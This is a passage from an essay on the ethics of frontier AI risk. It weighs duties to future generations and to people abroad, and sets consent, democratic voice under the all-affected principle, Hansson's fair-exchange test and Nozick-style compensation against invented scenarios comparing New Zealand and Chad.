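The children in the ruined world are the easier case. They will have the same needs as anyone else, and a person who buries broken glass in a wood does wrong even if the child who steps on it is born ten years later. Parfit raised a difficulty called the *non-identity problem*. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so a careful AI policy might lead to different people being born. Someone born into the ruined world could not then say that the careless policy had left them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most philosophers still think the careless policy is wrong, but they disagree about why. One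 plausible answer is that people can have a claim to safety and food even if respecting that claim would have meant they never existed.

Cosmopolitans disagree more deeply about extinction. Parfit thought the difference between a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity and one that killed everyone was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. A utilitarian who counts future happiness will usually agree. This can reverse the verdict on the invented model. A year's delay postpones the medicine by a year, while extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may justify a long delay.

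A rights theorist may reply that a person who is never born has no rights and cannot suffer an injustice. On this view, extinction is wrong mainly because it kills the people alive at the time. As with the legal threshold, the risk of their deaths usually justifies precautions by itself, so the status of the unborn matters only when the chance of extinction is very small.

International law gives future people some recognition but does not settle this dispute. *Due Regard for Future Generations?* (Foster, 2024) argues that the no-harm rule protects the interests of "others" and that these can include future populations. At a minimum, Foster suggests, states may have to avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on them. Her argument concerns climate change, where today's emissions foreseeably worsen conditions for later generations. The argument applies better to lasting damage from AI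 than to extinction, which would leave no future population whose interests a state could consider.

Giving priority to compatriots also supports caution about extinction. Miller borrows the historian Ernest Renan's idea that a nation includes a will to preserve what its members have inherited. McMahan likewise thinks people owe it to their nation to pass its culture on to their descendants. Extinction would end every nation, so a government that cared only about its own people, past and future, would have almost as much reason to prevent it as a cosmopolitan. It would have much less reason to prevent a catastrophe likely to happen only to other countries.

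## Consent, voice and a fair share of the benefits

According to the cosmopolitan argument, a government that helps endanger people abroad owes them either strong precautions or a justification they could accept. The government might argue that they agreed to the risk, that they had a say in the decision, that they gain enough from AI to make the risk worthwhile, or that it will pay them for bearing it.

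### Whether anyone has agreed

A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation. Such consent "opens the border for crossings", as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick put it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For the consent to be valid, the patient must know roughly what the operation involves and be able to avoid it by refusing.

If every risky act needed the consent of everyone it endangered, almost nothing could go ahead. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that any resident could forbid others to drive through the town, and the drivers could forbid the resident to burn coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Under such a rule, any one of the world's 8 billion people could block a frontier model that put everyone at risk.

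Governments could consent on behalf of their people, which would cut the number of vetoes to about 190, though China could still block every American model. Suppose Kenya's parliament held public hearings, studied the test results and accepted the risk from a model in return for help with making vaccines. That consent would deserve respect, much like a national vote to build a nuclear power station, although a strict follower of Nozick would still want permission from each Kenyan who objected. If a president instead signed in secret for a private payment, that would not count as consent from the country's people.

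A powerful state can also obtain consent that means very little. In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll so that the United States could test atomic bombs there, "for the good of mankind". Their leader, Juda, agreed. The islanders had no way to judge the danger, and they were dealing with an officer whose navy controlled the islands. They expected to return soon, but their descendants still cannot safely resettle Bikini.

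Joining an AI summit does not amount to consent either. Kenya, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's summit in 2023. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and promises co-operation against it. A state does not accept a danger by signing a warning about it, and Kenya could cite the declaration if it objected to risks created by the United States or China.

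Using AI is not a good sign of consent either. A nurse in Nairobi who stops using her chatbot is still just as exposed to an engineered virus, so she has no way to refuse the risk. Most people also have not used AI recently. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. Even in the United Arab Emirates, which had the highest rate, about 30 per cent did not.

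A government might instead appeal to *hypothetical consent*, the claim that reasonable people would agree if asked. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules about risk. Someone who judges a risk by its average outcome might accept a model that would probably cure cancer but had a tiny chance of destroying civilisation, while someone who always avoids the worst possible outcome would refuse it.

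Opinion surveys give some indirect evidence of what people would say. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned (*Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in India (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

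Pew did not ask about catastrophe. A Brazilian worried about losing a job may never have thought about engineered viruses, and a South Korean excited about AI may still want strict tests. Still, the answers undermine any claim that the world has plainly welcomed the technology. A finding more relevant to who should decide, also from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), is that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the main host states, the United States and China.

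### A vote for everyone affected

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. An older form of the idea is the Latin legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the idea is appealing because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they barely control.

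Robert Goodin defended the principle in its widest form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), arguing that a vote should go to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He included all possible decisions to avoid circularity, because whom a vote affects can depend on its result, and the result depends on who votes. If Congress votes on whether to allow the release of a dangerous model, for example, Kenyans will be deeply affected if the answer is yes and hardly at all if it is no, so nobody could choose the electorate by waiting for the result. And since Congress could always put something dangerous on its agenda, Kenyans would need a permanent vote.

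Critics object that this would give everyone a vote on everything. Goodin accepts this conclusion in *Democratically Binding* (2011) and calls the ideal "one big global democracy". Americans would then cast about 4 per cent of the votes on how to run schools in Ohio. Goodin thinks this would do no harm, because the votes of people with no interest in a question would be random and cancel out. But he assumes that people vote only on their interests, and some voters might enjoy spoiling a rival country's schools. He also concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited.

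His best argument is that if democracy takes existing communities as given, nobody can object on democratic grounds when a community denies the vote to women or the working class. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks Kenyans should have no say just because they are not Americans. But it does not follow that everyone affected by a decision should get a vote on it. Nozick imagines a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will greatly affect all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

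Because Kenyans have a right not to be killed, whereas the suitors have no right to marry her, a narrower principle could give people a say only in decisions that put their rights at serious risk. That would leave Ohio's schools to Ohio. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* discusses another way to narrow the principle, which is to give each person influence in proportion to what they have at stake. For extinction the stakes are much the same everywhere, so Americans would still have only about 4 per cent of the influence over how much of that risk to accept, and no American government is likely to agree to that.

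Future generations, like people abroad, cannot vote in the state whose decisions affect them. Goodin argues that a democracy must give future generations "equivalent protections", perhaps through a commissioner who can complain when the state neglects its duties to them. A host state could similarly give people abroad an advocate with access to test results and the power to delay a release for a month. Goodin doubts that anyone can speak well for people living 300 years from now, but foreigners are easier to represent because they are alive, and exposed states could choose the advocate themselves.

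Consulting other states, which international law already sometimes requires, is a lighter duty for the host than getting their consent. Its weakness is that a developer could release a model the morning after sixty governments objected to it. To give other states a say, the host has to consult them while it can still change its plans, and then answer their objections in public. Even then, a country such as Kenya might be heard and overruled, but it could still learn something useful. So could a host such as the United States, which may not know that most of another country's hospitals depend on one vulnerable piece of software.

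### Hansson's fair exchange

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others and asks what could override it. A larger benefit for somebody else is not enough, because that would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. It would be enough if the person exposed got the larger benefit, but requiring that of every act would forbid most driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip.

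He therefore looks at whole systems of risk. People let others drive and, in exchange, may drive themselves. They can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a family may live beside a factory whose product it never buys, but buy from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. A risk might be acceptable if it belongs to a system that benefits each person exposed to it.

Hansson thinks this is still too weak. In a society with two classes, the lower class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So in the final version of his proposal, which he first published in 2003, the system must also be equitable, giving everyone at risk a fair share of the advantages.

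Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would willingly let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the same freedom. A Kenyan driver, for example, endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger her. Frontier AI does not fit this simple kind of exchange, because Kenya has no frontier developer with which to endanger Americans. For the exchange to be fair, Kenyans have to receive something else.

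The benefits other nations receive might include the technology itself. Microsoft estimates that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the rich countries, used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these estimates in *微软报告* (2026). The gap has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6, but people in the North were nearly 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both periods.

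Microsoft attributes the gap to shortages of electricity, internet access and skills. About 66 per cent of people in the South have internet access, compared with 90 per cent in the North, and 48 per cent have basic digital skills, compared with 70 per cent. But Microsoft's estimates count anyone who used a generative AI product, even an old free chatbot, so they are a poor measure of access to the best systems. Safety measures can restrict that access further. When the American government had OpenAI limit a new model to trusted partners, it may have made people abroad safer, but it also kept most of them from using the model.

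AI use is also a poor measure of benefit. An AI-designed malaria vaccine could save a child who never touches a computer, but it might not reach that child. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries.

### New Zealand and Chad

Neither New Zealand nor Chad hosts a frontier AI developer, and any public money New Zealand has in one, for instance through shares held by a pension fund, is small. In early 2026, 43 per cent of working-age New Zealanders used generative AI. Hardly anyone in Chad can use it, because only about one person in eight has electricity.

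Suppose a frontier model adds the same small risk of death in both countries and also speeds up medical research. The numbers below are invented and are in lives per million people per year.

| | Lives saved | Deaths, on average | Better off overall? | Fair share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 20 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Chad, with almost no access | 0.2 | 1 | No | No |
| Chad, with a little access | 1.1 | 1 | Barely | No |

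If Chadians have almost no access to AI, imposing the risk on them fails Hansson's test outright. With a little access, they come out slightly ahead, like the lower class in Hansson's example, but they could still complain that the system is unfair. New Zealanders as a group have no such complaint, but Hansson's test applies to individuals, so a New Zealander who got nothing from AI could also object.

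Chad could gain more than New Zealand. About one Chadian child in ten dies before the age of five, many of them from malaria and other diseases that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Research on those diseases might save more lives per million people there than a new cancer drug would save in New Zealand. That depends largely on which research governments support and who pays to deliver the results.

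Hansson leaves open how much belongs to "the system". If American officials could count every benefit Chad has ever had from foreign technology, they could say that antibiotics and mobile phones had already made up for the danger from AI, and almost any new risk would count as acceptable. It seems fairer to count only benefits that the risky work helps to produce.

Trading risks for benefits is also harder to justify when the risk is a catastrophe. Hansson notes that people can rely on averages for road accidents, because there are so many that chance evens out, but not for something like a nuclear war. An AI catastrophe would similarly either not happen or kill millions of people at once. If it came early, a family in Chad would die before receiving the vaccines that were supposed to make the risk worthwhile.

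A bargain can be good for people who never agreed to it. Some people would turn down the New Zealand terms, and Hansson's rule does not require anyone to ask them. Rich countries would probably also overestimate what counts as a fair share for Chad, which is a reason to combine the exchange with a real say for Chadians.

### Paying people for the risk

Goodin suggests compensation as a fallback if outsiders cannot have a vote. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving people no worse off than they would have been without the act. He then asks why a society should not allow any harmful act if its victims are fully compensated.

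One of his answers is that allowing people to harm others as long as they compensate them would cause fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises the same $2,000, the listener will spend the month afraid. Most of the people frightened by such a policy would never be attacked, so they would never be paid. Another answer is that full compensation only makes up for the harm, so the person who caused it keeps all the profit. In a negotiation, the victim could have demanded a share.

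A risky act may be so unlikely to hurt any particular person that it frightens no one, even though many such acts together would. Nozick thinks banning them all would be too strict, but then someone has to choose which to allow, and he admits that this is hard without a central authority. The same problem arises when ten developers in several countries each add a small risk, because there is no world government to decide how many of them should continue.

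Death is the hardest case because no payment can compensate the person who died. Nozick's partial solution is for the law to order a payment to each victim's estate and let people sell the right to that payment while they are alive. A company that bought many of these rights would pay up to the chance of death multiplied by the award for each one. For the invented frontier model used earlier, which causes an average of 10,000 deaths a year, an award of $10 million per death would make each person's right worth about $12.50 a year.

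This works for deaths that happen one at a time. If 10 million people died together, the developer in the earlier liability example could pay only 0.5 per cent of the awards. Buyers would know this in advance, so they would pay about six cents a year for the right instead of $12.50. In a worse catastrophe, the courts and the buyers might not survive.

The remaining option is to pay everyone at risk in advance, whether or not the harm ever happens. At $12.50 per person, that would cost $100 billion a year, ten times the revenue of the hypothetical developer in the earlier example. Nozick expected such payments to be enormously expensive to administer. Letting each country negotiate its own price would be cheaper but unfair, because very poor people might accept a dollar, and endangering Chad would then cost far less than endangering New Zealand.

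If a developer cannot pay for the harm it might cause, a government may have to stop it, which raises the question of whether the developer should be compensated. Nozick generally favours compensating people who are forbidden an ordinary activity for safety's sake, such as epileptics barred from driving. But he says neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, if the manufacturer has other ways to make a living. A frontier developer that had to hold back one model while selling others would be in much the same position.

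Advance payments could do more good if governments spent them on protection. At $12.50 a person, Chad, with roughly 20 million people, would receive $250 million a year, enough to pay for laboratories that could detect a new virus and clinics that could treat it. Chadians would be less likely to die in a catastrophe, and they would have the clinics even if no catastrophe came. But the money would not count as consent, and a developer that had paid would still have to test its models.
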